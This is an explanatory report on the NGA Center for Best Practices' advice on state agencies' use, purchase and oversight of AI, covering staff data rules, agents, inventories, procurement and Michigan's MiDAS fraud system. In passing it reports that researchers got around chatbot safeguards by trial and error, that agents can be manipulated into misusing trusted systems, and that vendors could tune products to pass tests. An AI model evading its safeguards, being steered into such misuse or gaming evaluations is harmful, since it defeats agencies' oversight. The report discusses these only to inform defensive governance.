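# The NGA Center for Best Practices on AI in State Government Operations

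## What is the NGA Center for Best Practices, and what has it published on AI in state agencies?

The National Governors Association (NGA), founded in 1908, is the bipartisan membership body of the 55 governors of the US states and territories. The NGA Center for Best Practices (the Center) advises governors' offices on policy and shares what other states have tried. Since 2023 its work has included artificial intelligence (AI), particularly how state agencies should use, buy and oversee it. Most of the Center's publications on AI in state agencies summarize talks by invited experts and state officials, so a recommendation on NGA's website may come from the Center, a speaker, or a state describing its own practice.

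A separate NGA team, Government Relations, handles lobbying. It takes the governors' shared priorities to Congress, the White House and federal agencies, while the Center works with state officials, according to NGA's *Governor Office Engagement*. Governors also take public positions through NGA themselves. In October 2026, Maryland's Wes Moore, the NGA chair, announced a group of governors to respond to AI (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). The next month, the group issued principles meant partly to inform the incoming Congress (NGA, 2026, *Governors Call for AI Action*). The principles would have a federal framework address national risks and leave states to protect consumers, workers and children, as summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *'Humans must stay in control'*. They mainly concern who should regulate AI, so an agency that wants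 to know whether its caseworkers may use a chatbot would look to the Center instead.

The Center and NGA differ more in function than in staff. The Center is formally a separate tax-exempt organization, formed in 1974. According to its tax return for the year to June 2025, *NGA FY25 Form 990 Public Disclosure* (2026), it leases all its employees from NGA, and its executive director, chief operating officer and chief financial officer each split their working week between the two organizations.

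The Center's recommendations don't bind states. A governor can put a recommendation into an executive order (a written instruction to the state's executive agencies), an agency can copy it into a policy, or both can ignore it.

### What agencies use AI for

Much of the advice concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. At the Center's first AI webinar, which NGA summarized in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (AI) in State Government*, Brown University computer scientist Ellie Pavlick explained how generative AI differs from older systems. An older model often takes in a table of data and returns a narrow answer, such as whether it will rain. A generative model first learns to predict the next word in a sentence, then longer sequences, and its output is open-ended. That output can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot.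 When Pavlick asked one system for her biography, it made up awards she had never received.

State officials at the same webinar talked about productivity and efficiency, and most of their examples involved the older kind of AI. Ohio used it to predict unemployment insurance fraud and ran chatbots on the state website. Washington used image recognition to detect wildfires and had cautiously begun using Copilot, a generative tool, to write software. Utah's agriculture department identified livestock brands from images, which staff had previously done by hand.

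### How the Center gives advice

According to NGA, the Center's audience includes governors and their aides, procurement officials, chief information officers, and the offices that run automated systems for benefits, hiring or fraud detection.

The Center shares some of its advice through public webinars and lists of links. Much of the rest goes to standing networks of staff who do the same job in different states. NGA briefs governors' legal counsel every month, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, and the Center's home page, *NGA Center for Best Practices*, also describes a monthly briefing for criminal justice advisers. Other networks meet at annual institutes. People from more than 40 states and territories attended the August 2026 institute for cybersecurity advisers, which had AI on its agenda (Beauregard, 2026, *NGA Convenes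 Governors' Cybersecurity Advisors Annual Institute to Shape Cyber Defense*). The Center also holds staff calls and convenes working groups.

The Center also gives advice that presumably never reaches its website. According to its tax return, it held one-on-one meetings and received hundreds of requests for research and technical assistance in a single year, across all subjects. The public record therefore probably understates what governors' offices have heard from the Center about AI, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

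### The record since 2023

- September 2023: The Center held its introductory webinar with the AAAS EPI Center, the arm of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that brings scientific evidence to policymakers. Technology chiefs from Washington, Ohio and Utah spoke, and touched on their rules for staff.
- October 2023: The Center issued version 4.0 of its *State Resource List* (2023), two pages of links to federal, state and local action on AI. A disclaimer at the top reads "not meant to be complete or comprehensive".
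- December 2023: A second webinar with the AAAS EPI Center dealt with risk. In NGA's summary, *Mitigating AI Risks in State Government*, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, presents a federal draft policy as a model for states, and officials from Washington and Virginia describe their own work.
- February 2024: NGA briefed governors' offices on legal and regulatory questions about AI.
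- September 2024: State officials met for two days in Washington, DC, to discuss generative AI.
- April 2025: The monthly briefing for governors' legal counsel returned to AI law and executive orders.
- 2025: The institute for health and human services advisers took up AI, including how to buy it.
- January 2026: The Center launched a working group on AI and the future of work with the Center for Civic Futures and the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* promised governors a "roadmap" that November.
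- May 2026: A briefing for criminal justice advisers covered AI.
- June 2026: A staff call dealt with AI in appointments work, the process by which governors' offices fill posts on boards and commissions.

The resource list is the only item here that the Center wrote as a reference work. It gives titles, dates and links, with almost no comment on which state's policy is worth copying. The Center kept adding to it. Version 4.0 has executive-branch entries for twelve states, and version 6.0, the *State Resource List* (2024) of January 11, has sixteen, including a Maryland executive order issued three days earlier. Both versions refer readers to an August 2022 draft of the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, although NIST had released the finished framework in January 2023. NGA's own summary of the September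 2023 webinar mentions that release.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no formal brief, toolkit or model policy from the Center on how agencies should use AI. The Center does publish such documents on other subjects, and its home page lists recent toolkits for administrators of food-assistance job training and for states that want to measure skills-based hiring. *NGA Library*, the association's catalog, features a *Policy Academy to Strengthen Benefits Systems Through Innovative Technology*, in which up to six states get twelve months of help with food assistance and Medicaid. NGA's recent writing on AI is mostly about subjects other than state government's own use of it. *In Summary* covers the White House's proposals for federal law, and *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts* describes a $1 million partnership to help workers through the changes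 AI brings.

The working group's roadmap could fill part of the gap, since one of its four planned parts covers how state government organizes its own workforce around AI. In July, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) still gave November 2026 as the release date. No published copy had appeared by early December, but an earlier version of NGA's project page mentions a December meeting to unveil the document, so it may just be late.

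### The September 2024 meeting

The Center held its fullest program on AI in state agencies on September 25 and 26, 2024, at McKinsey's Washington office. This is apparently the event that the Center's tax return calls its "inaugural convening" on AI policy. The schedule, which NGA published in *Navigating the GenAI Frontier*, lists six sessions on the first day.

| Session | Speakers | Moderator |
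|---|---|---|
| Enabling the workforce with generative AI tools | Harrison MacRae, Pennsylvania | None listed |
| "Storrowed", a generative AI exercise | Mitch Weiss, Harvard Business School | None listed |
| The state of generative AI in the public sector | Nishant Shah, Maryland; Afua Bruce, ANB Advisory Group; Rita Konaev, Google Public Sector; Traci Lee, OpenAI | Tim Ward, McKinsey |
| Success stories across the states | Beth Noveck, New Jersey; Christian Napier, Utah; Ted Goessling, Minnesota; Roger Waynick, Tennessee | Cass Madison, Tech Talent Project |
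| Key enablers for adoption | Jennifer Anastasoff, Tech Talent Project; Kasia Chmielinski, United Nations and Data Nutrition Project; Mitch Weiss; Santi Garces, City of Boston | Timothy Blute, director of the Center |
| Managing risks | Danyelle Solomon, Microsoft; Josiah Raiche, Vermont; Conrad Stosz, US AI Safety Institute at NIST; Theodora Skeadas, Humane Intelligence | Carrie Bishop, Bloomberg Philanthropies |

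The second day consisted of four workshops for state officials only. In the first, on "aspirations", they worked on ambitious but realistic goals for generative AI, to help prioritize competing demands. In the second, they compared their existing uses of the technology and what they had learned from them. The third covered how to reorganize an agency to adopt generative AI. In the last, each participant chose two or three critical actions and looked for other states to work with. NGA does not name the people who led the workshops.

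All four workshops had adoption as their goal. One of the six sessions on the first day was a roundtable on risk, and no workshop on the second day was about it. One innocent explanation is that governors' offices had asked for help getting started. NGA's account lists sessions and speakers but does not summarize what anyone said, so a reader cannot learn what the Microsoft speaker recommended on risk or whether the Vermont official agreed.

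### Partners, money and independence

Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, have an interest in what governors' offices hear, and NGA offers them a formal way to reach those offices. According to *NGA Partners*, organizations that contribute to its partners program can bring causes they care about to the attention of governors and their top aides, and can showcase their work for public-sector clients. McKinsey, Microsoft and Amazon are in the top tier of partners, OpenAI is in the second, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA are in the third. Google is not on the list. The list covers only current partners, so it does not show who was a partner in September 2024.

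McKinsey's role deserves the closest look because the firm hosted the 2024 meeting, the head of its state and local practice moderated the session with Google and OpenAI, and it is a partner in the working group that is writing the roadmap. At a working group roundtable in early 2026, McKinsey presented its own research estimating that more than half of US work hours could theoretically be automated with existing technology. The closing speaker that day was Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of the chipmaker NVIDIA. *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable* reports that he urged states to fund AI, including models, data centers and energy, as they fund water and electricity, without expecting a quick payback. NVIDIA's chips go into those data centers. NGA attributes the argument to him without endorsing it, but does not mention that NVIDIA is a partner.

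At NGA's 2024 winter meeting, technology investor Marc Andreessen argued to governors that government should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, according to *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities*.

The programs as a whole look less one-sided. Of the seventeen speakers at the September 2024 meeting, seven worked for states, one for a city, one for a federal agency and three for companies that sell AI. The other five were a Harvard professor, a consultant and three people from nonprofits or the United Nations. Neither of the 2023 webinars had a company speaker, and at the second, a civil liberties group gave the most detailed advice on risk in the whole record. The resource list includes a Ford Foundation guide to vetting technology vendors, and its resources section has nothing by an AI company. The American Civil Liberties Union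 is also an NGA partner.

In its statement about its partners, NGA describes a "trusted, bipartisan environment" with a variety of perspectives, open to organizations of any size or industry. This addresses concerns about party politics but not commercial interest. The statement has no rule on what a partner may sponsor or whether a speaker must disclose a contribution.

No evidence has emerged that a partner changed a recommendation. Partners do have documented access, which in some cases includes helping to set the agenda, and that may matter more than a seat on a panel. I can't estimate their influence with any precision, because the Center has published too few recommendations of its own for influence to show in them.

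The Center took in $15.7 million in the year to June 2025, including $13.2 million in contributions and grants, and spent $16.7 million. The revenue statement in its tax return has no line for partner contributions, so it does not show whether partners fund the Center. Partners may pay NGA instead.

The same return shows weak spots in oversight. Employees must report a conflict of interest in writing as soon as it arises, and the Center's leadership was working on "a more thorough" policy for the following year. The bylaws call for four governors on the board, with no more than two from one party. According to the return, Moore was the only independent voting member that year, and the leadership hoped to add others in July 2026. *NGA Center for Best Practices Board* instead lists Oklahoma's Kevin Stitt as chair for 2024–2025, with the governors of Vermont and Connecticut as members. NGA has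 not publicly reconciled the two accounts.

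## What does the guidance say about staff use of generative AI and the data they put into it?

The Center's published advice comes mainly from its two 2023 webinars, and the recommendations are the speakers' own. At the first, Brown University computer scientist Ellie Pavlick named three major risks of generative AI. Models make up answers when they have no database to ground them. Their safeguards also fail. OpenAI and Google had tried to stop their models from writing false news stories or explaining how to make a bomb, but researchers easily got around the limits by trial and error. Finally, models pick up bias from the web in ways that are hard to inspect. NGA reports her example that a request for a picture of a surgeon will most likely produce a white man.

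Pavlick still advised states to start using the technology, within safe or "sandboxed" domains, so that they could adapt quickly as it improved. A sandbox is a test environment kept apart from live systems. NGA's summary doesn't include criteria for moving a tool out of a sandbox.

### Washington's rules for staff

Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's technology agency, published *Interim Guidelines for Purposeful and Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) a month before that webinar. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, presented them at the second webinar. Her slides are in the same deck as Alexandra Reeve Givens's *Advancing Responsible AI* (2023).

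Under the guidelines, staff should check AI output for errors and bias, label it when they use it officially, and record who reviewed it and how. Anyone who has a tool summarize a document should also read the whole document. This catches invented facts if staff actually do it, but it takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. Reviewing documents one at a time can't reveal bias that shows only across many cases. For example, each summary may look fair on its own even if a hundred of them together describe one group of claimants more harshly than another.

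The guidelines also "strongly advised" agencies to keep all non-public data out of publicly accessible tools such as ChatGPT. Ruckle linked this to the state's ethics law, which forbids employees to disclose confidential information to any person not entitled to it. The law counts a company as a person, so a prompt could apparently be an unlawful disclosure even if nobody at the company reads it. The rule depends on staff obeying it, and an agency may not know when someone breaks it. In Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up*, Eric Trexler of the security company Palo Alto Networks points out that unsanctioned use can be as simple as visiting a site and submitting data. His company sells tools for inspecting that traffic, but the problem he describes is real.

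Finally, NGA says residents who use a state chatbot should have an easy way to reach a person. This helps residents who notice a bad answer, but someone who believes a confidently worded wrong answer about eligibility may not apply.

Washington has since made parts of this binding. Under WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), agencies must verify AI-generated content and must not put non-public data into unlicensed AI tools without appropriate contracts. The policy is less strict than the 2023 guidelines in other areas, with no general labeling rule and a requirement to consider a process for human review only for high-risk generative systems. It does not list the 2023 guidelines as replaced, so they may still fill those gaps.

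### Utah's internal systems

Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, said in the first webinar that the state used AI only inside its own enterprise system, not on the open web, so that data in prompts would not become public. Utah was still drafting its generative AI policy at the time.

This approach protects a careless employee better than Washington's prompt rule does, because the approved tool is already the safer one. It doesn't stop an employee from opening a public chatbot on a phone. It also doesn't specify who inside the government may see the data, or for how long. NGA's summary adds that this approach helps to ensure quality outputs, which is doubtful, because a model can produce false information as easily on a state network as anywhere else unless the state also connects it to reliable records.

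A state may control the login page of an "internal" AI tool while a technology company runs the model on its own servers. The protection then depends on what the company has agreed to do with the prompts.

### What happens to the data afterward

Ruckle pointed out in slides that agencies need more data to build, train and maintain AI, and listed the resulting privacy risks. NGA defines two of these risks, data persistence as keeping data longer than needed and data repurposing as using data for a purpose other than the one the agency collected it for.

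Washington applied its existing privacy principles to generative AI. Under the data minimization principle, agencies collect, use and disclose only the minimum information necessary, and keep it only as long as the original purpose and the retention rules require (Washington State, 2023). A separate WaTech (2024) policy requires agencies to dispose of personal information once neither the purpose nor the retention rules require keeping it.

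Under the purpose limitation principle, an agency must state why it is collecting information and should not use it for anything incompatible with that reason unless the person consents. This is hard to apply to training a model on old case files. Washington State lists research as an example of a compatible purpose, and an agency could describe a great deal of AI development as research, but it is unclear from the principles how much of that work would qualify.

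### A caseworker and a benefits file

A caseworker preparing for an interview might want a chatbot to summarize a 60-page benefits file that contains pay records, a medical report and notes about the claimant's children.

1. The caseworker can't use a free public chatbot. Washington's rules keep non-public data out of it, and Utah's approach keeps staff off it altogether. Deleting the claimant's name may not help, since details that look harmless alone can identify someone in combination.
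2. If the agency has a licensed tool with a contract that covers confidential data, the caseworker can go ahead, but should upload only the pages that matter for the interview. The medical report stays out unless it bears on the claim.
3. Preparing for the interview fits the purpose for which the agency collected the file. Saving the summary to train a fraud-detection model probably does not.
4. The caseworker reads the file and checks the summary against it. Suppose the summary has the claimant missing an appointment that the claimant had in fact rescheduled. A caseworker who has read the file will fix this. One who hasn't may open the interview with a false accusation.
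5. The agency deletes the uploaded copy when it no longer needs it. The caseworker can't just clear the chat, though, because WaTech notes that AI inputs and outputs may be public records with their own retention periods.
6. The claimant already has a person to talk to, so the rule about chatbots adds little here. Washington agencies must be open about how AI tools process personal information, but they can do this in a general privacy notice. The claimant may never learn that this particular summary existed.

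### How much staff use it

The best figures come from *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run state technology offices. In the summer of 2025, 51 state and territory chief information officers (CIOs) answered the survey, and 82% said that employees in their own organization used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The 82% is a share of CIOs, and a CIO could answer yes if only a few people in the office used a chatbot every day. Route Fifty and a later NASCIO report both present it instead as a share of employees, which would be a much stronger finding.

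In the same survey, 90% of CIOs reported pilot projects and 51% had a sandbox, so about half of the states had the kind of setting Pavlick recommended. Only 25% had dedicated funding.

States have chosen quite different tools. The details below come from Sofi (2026), in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*.

| State | Tool | Reported scale | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | NJ AI Assistant, an open-source interface on Microsoft's cloud | More than 15,000 employees have used it, at about $1 per user per month | The state controls the interface |
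| Colorado | Gemini Advanced, a commercial Google product | 1,700 licenses in 20 agencies | Staff complete training and an attestation before they get access |
| Pennsylvania | ChatGPT Enterprise, a commercial OpenAI product | 3,000 employees in 35 agencies | Training before access, and a union agreement that bars AI from disciplinary decisions |
| New York | AI Pro, a state-built assistant powered by Gemini | Expanding from 1,200 pilot users to more than 100,000 employees | The announcement links to no terms on prompt data |

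New Jersey's cost is very low, but Sofi does not break it down, so the figure may exclude pay for the staff who build and maintain the assistant. The user count includes everyone who has tried the tool since July 2024, not just those who rely on it. There is no Colorado price to compare it with.

### Is use growing faster than oversight?

Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that most states have not shown the public what governs their AI tools. The main example is New York, where the state comptroller audited four agencies in April 2025 and found that the state's AI policy gave them too little guidance. A year later the state extended AI Pro to its whole workforce. Officials call it a secure environment, but Sofi found no public document that explains what this means or whether the state's standard contract terms on AI apply to Google.

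The argument's statistics are weaker than its example. Sofi dates the 82% figure to late 2024, but it comes from the summer of 2025. Sofi also compares it with a Pew finding that 24% of states had data governance for generative AI, but in NASCIO's own 2025 survey that share was 53%. The gap is much smaller than Sofi suggests, though still considerable.

State CIOs respond that the rules already exist. NASCIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lobbying paper against federal bans on state AI laws, describes state policies as addressing data protection, ethical use and cybersecurity. Meredith Ward, NASCIO's deputy executive director, argues in a statement published by Deloitte (2026) that governments can move faster without giving up safeguards if they involve security chiefs early. Massachusetts CIO Jason Snyder gave a more concrete example at NASCIO's 2025 conference, saying that his state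 had set up a center to work through the risks of making a pilot permanent and that twelve pilots had since gone into production.

The newest figures partly support the CIOs. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that 78% of state CIOs had an AI governance framework in 2026, up from 65% in 2025. In a separate NASCIO survey of AI officials from 33 states and territories, 97% had AI policies or guidance, but only slightly more than half could enforce compliance. Code for America (2026), a government technology nonprofit, likewise found that governance structures had grown particularly quickly and that states lagged most in measuring results.

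The claim that states lack rules is therefore hard to defend. Sofi's narrower complaint, that the public can't see which rules apply to a given tool, is stronger, and none of these replies addresses it. Both sides agree that governance should come first, and NASCIO itself has advised states to have a robust governance framework in place before widespread adoption.

### Do rules for chatbots cover agents?

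An AI agent carries out tasks as well as drafting text. In NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a tool becomes an agent when it starts to take limited actions, such as filing a help ticket or filling in a form with data it has collected. More advanced agents manage a whole process, such as a benefits application from intake to decision, while people handle exceptions and hold final authority.

Eight states told NASCIO that they already had some agents in production, but the number depends on what each state calls an agent. One of NASCIO's examples, a Virginia pilot that scans regulations for conflicts with statute, sounds closer to document review. Texas's transportation department is testing an agent that helps assign complaints to staff, and Alaska has begun a small internal trial for its resident services app, according to Government Technology.

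Neither of the Center's 2023 webinar summaries mentions agents, and the rules in them fit agents poorly. Output review works when a person reads a draft before it is used, but an agent can change a payment record before anyone reviews the change. The prompt rule controls what an employee types in, but an agent can fetch confidential data on its own through its connections to other systems. Utah's approach may keep that data from becoming public, but an agent inside the state's systems may also be able to reach more of them. Agents that remember past interactions also make data persistence harder to control.

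Pavlick's point about safeguards also matters more with agents. NASCIO warns that someone can manipulate an agent into misusing trusted systems, and that the damage may be done before a person notices. Drawing on a list from the software security group OWASP, it recommends giving agents the minimum permissions for each task and credentials that expire quickly. A person should approve sensitive actions such as deleting data or transferring funds. These controls apply before the agent acts, so they suit agents better than a rule about proofreading does. NASCIO also advises states to update their policies to cover agents.

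Washington's December 2025 policy does not mention agents, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include them, so the general duty to assess and manage risk applies. The policy's specific checks, however, concern the accuracy of content. WaTech's undated web page *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap* adds "meaningful human oversight" to the principles that Ruckle presented in 2023, but does not explain what oversight of an agent would involve.

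Oregon has gone further. Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026), in force since June, expressly covers agents, prohibits staff from using unapproved AI for work, and provides for monitoring to find those who do. Agencies that build custom AI software must do so in an approved sandbox or development environment. The policy alone does not specify which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. For detailed standards, including how to document human involvement, it refers agencies to a risk framework that the state had yet to establish.

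## What should an agency check before it buys or deploys an AI system?

At the December 2023 webinar, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology explained what agencies should check before they buy or deploy an AI system. She drew on a draft US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum with rules for federal agencies' use and purchase of AI. The recommendations are hers and OMB's, and NGA's summary introduces them as elements that can help states.

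Put in working order, the advice is:

1. Make an AI inventory, a list of the AI systems that agencies use.
2. Mark each system that affects people's rights or safety.
3. For every marked system, complete an impact assessment, a written review of whom the system could harm, how, and what will prevent it. Test the system in real conditions and have someone independent evaluate it. Train the operators, set a threshold at which a person must review a case, and keep monitoring after launch.
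4. If the system affects rights, also test it for discrimination before and after launch, consult the groups it affects, and tell people when AI meaningfully influences a decision about them.

The fourth step in Reeve Givens's slides also includes consideration by a person, a remedy, and a way to opt out. NGA's summary omits these, although they are probably what a wrongly accused person needs most.

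The second step matters a lot because an agency that marks a system as harmless skips every later check. The agency making that decision is often the one that wants the system.

### Why the law calls for notice and review

The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that someone is legally entitled to as a kind of property. Before stopping those benefits, an agency generally has to tell the person why and give them a fair chance to dispute the decision. If the agency can't get the reason from a vendor's software, it can tell the claimant only that a computer flagged the claim, and the claimant can't point out that the software used the wrong wage record, for example.

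According to NGA's summary, most lawsuits over AI have concerned due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions. Agencies were sued for adopting a tool without telling the public or properly considering it, or for using one that worked badly or inconsistently. A letter to each claimant doesn't replace public notice of the system. States have their own procedure acts, so an agency's lawyers would need to check what their state's law requires before launch.

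### The unemployment fraud case

Reeve Givens's main example was a system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud that seems to have wrongly accused 20,000 to 40,000 people. NGA's summary attributes the errors to a "miscorrelation in data sets" and says people lost their benefits immediately and faced substantial fines.

The system is almost certainly the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), though NGA doesn't name it. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello state UIA is lousy at detecting fraud and answering calls*, a union newspaper article, gives the same range for MiDAS. The cause also matches. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a major fault in importing data, which meant the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed.

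MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% were wrong, a total of more than 20,000 false accusations. Boing Boing (2016) reported that another 30,000 were still awaiting review. The webinar's lower figure is well supported. For the total to reach 40,000, about two thirds of the remaining accusations would also have to be false, which is plausible given the error rate, but the 2016 review did not establish it.

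Testing in real conditions was the check most likely to catch the error before launch. Staff could have picked 20 of the system's accusations at random and reviewed each case by hand. At a 93% error rate, about 18 or 19 would have been false. The test would have needed live data, because the fault was in importing records and a demonstration on clean sample files might not have revealed it.

Monitoring could have caught MiDAS's false fraud findings within months. Fraud findings jumped as soon as the state switched the system on, according to Boing Boing. The state auditor found that fraud held up in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that monitors only appeals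 will miss everyone who never understood the accusation, so it should also recheck a sample of the accusations that nobody contested.

Human review would have prevented much of the harm if it had come before the state stopped payments. MiDAS replaced human adjudicators, as law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015), and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. The agency said employees would double-check the findings starting in fall 2015, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). But a reviewer who saw only the incomplete record MiDAS had used might have approved the same mistake.

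An impact assessment would have prompted the agency to consider how a false accusation could harm a claimant, but it would have found the import fault only if someone had traced the records to their source. Independent evaluation matters here because the unemployment agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and in 2015 state officials were still crediting MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud. The state auditor eventually evaluated the system independently, but by then it had been accusing people for more than two years.

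Some of the steps would have done little in Michigan. The state already knew it had the system, so an inventory would have added little. Bias tests compare groups, so a system that is wrong about nearly everyone can pass them. Training operators doesn't help much when no operator reviews the software's decisions before they reach the claimant. Individual notice would not have stopped a false accusation, but clear notice would have let people correct it sooner, and those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

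### What became of the federal draft

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) finished the memorandum in March 2024 as M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The final version kept minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety. A year later, OMB director Russell Vought replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept many of the checks.

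NGA's summary still describes the 2023 draft as one of "the latest models", and the Center's January 2024 resource list also presents the guidance as unfinished. Both documents are two versions behind. The table compares the 2023 advice with M-25-21.

| 2023 advice | Federal practice under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Yearly, with a public version; the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt |
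| Separate marks for rights and safety | One "high-impact" category |
| Impact assessment | Kept, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Tests in real conditions | Tests before launch that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent evaluation | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring and operator training | Kept |
| Threshold for human review | "Suitable" human oversight, with no set threshold |
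| Bias tests before and after launch | No separate test; the assessment covers civil rights, and monitoring looks for violations |
| Consultation with affected groups | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to affected people | No general duty |
| Human consideration, remedy and opt-out (slides only) | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; no general opt-out |

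Most of the third step has therefore survived, but the extra protections for rights have been weakened or dropped. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at Reeve Givens's organization, likewise says in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Trump administration retained a significant number of the earlier practices. The loss of notice is still serious, since people can't easily use a right to appeal an AI-assisted decision if they don't know AI was involved. None of this binds the states, so a governor can keep the 2023 version of any item.

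A state that copied the current federal rules would also copy their definitions. A system counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21 presumes that systems for detecting benefit fraud qualify, and having a person involved doesn't automatically change that. An agency can argue that a system isn't high-impact because its staff relied mainly on other evidence, but an official must put that determination in writing.

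A bigger gap is that M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems whose behavior comes only from human-written rules. If MiDAS worked that way, none of these checks would apply to a new version of it. A false accusation does the same damage whether it comes from a learned model or a badly written rule, so states would do better to cover any automated system that makes or drives decisions about people.

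Agencies can also skip the minimum practices for a pilot of limited size and length if their chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot "when possible". Outside of pilots, the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and recertify the waiver every year.

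In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB added a condition that was not in the 2023 advice. The language models that agencies buy must produce "truthful" outputs without ideological manipulation, according to Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI* (2025).

### What inventories reveal and omit

Reeve Givens's slides cite Vermont's December 2022 inventory as an example for other states. Federal inventories now better show how such lists work under a deadline, because federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their published inventories.

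The best entries were informative. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and filled in nine compliance fields for them. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Comparing two versions of a list could reveal more. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but its new inventory marked a high-impact use as retired, and that use had been in a pilot a few months earlier.

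Other lists omitted important information. The General Services Administration gave no risk levels. The State Department's two remaining high-impact entries had no information about appeals. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished and monitoring rules were still being developed. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an update.

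The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the required practices. The change may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. An outsider needs the agency's reasons, as well as the label, to judge such a change.

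An entry for MiDAS could have listed a completed test, trained staff and an appeals process without revealing that most of the system's accusations were false. The 2023 advice partly addresses this by calling for templates that report the outcomes of high-risk uses to the public and staff. For a fraud system, the obvious outcomes to publish are the share of accusations confirmed on recheck and the share overturned on appeal.

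State inventories of AI applications have become common, though surveys differ on how common. The National Association of State Technology Directors (NASTD), whose members run state IT operations, surveyed states in October 2025 and got answers from 36 states and one territory. NASTD's *Research Revisited* (2025) reports that 70% had an inventory, up from 67% in 2024. The increase means little because the number of states that did not answer rose from eight in 2024, according to McCullough's *Where Are States Using AI?*, to 14 in 2025. The number reporting an inventory fell from about 28 to 26.

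In NASCIO's 2025 survey, 84% of CIOs said their states inventoried and documented uses of generative AI. The question asked about documenting uses in agencies and applications, and CIOs may say yes to that more easily than to having a finished list. NASCIO's November 2026 survey of AI officials lists inventories among common practices, and 83% of respondents said agencies had a process for submitting proposed AI uses for review, according to StateScoop. Neither figure measures how often a review changes or stops a project.

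### Putting the checks into a purchase

An agency that buys a system can carry out these checks only if the vendor allows them, which is the main reason for the procurement advice in NGA's summary. That advice, which again came from Reeve Givens and the OMB draft, says an agency should be able to test the technology, keep enough control and ownership of its data, and ensure quality, privacy and security. The agency also needs enough access to the system to meet due process requirements. In Michigan, this would have meant being able to see which records an accusation was based on.

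M-25-21 gives similar but more specific recommendations. Contracts should keep the government's rights to its data and to any improvements to that data, such as cleaning and labeling. They should prevent the vendor from using the data to train its commercial products without express permission, and guard against lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes too costly or difficult. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers federal AI purchases in more detail, according to OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026).

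If a federal agency can't see a system's code or data, M-25-21 requires it to test the system another way. It can send queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. A vendor that has the test data can tune its product to pass. The memorandum advises agencies to check for this, but withholding some test cases from the vendor is a simpler precaution.

Federal agencies and vendors have also found it hard to tell when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. The first assessment should come before the contract. Afterward, the agency has less leverage to ask for data access or the right to run its own tests, and it may have already paid for a system it shouldn't use. The agency should assess the system again once it runs on the agency's own data, since that is when a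 fault like Michigan's would appear.

At their 2025 institute, governors' health and human services advisers heard that states buying AI should involve several agencies, budget for the long term, define the outcome first, and expect to buy pilots.

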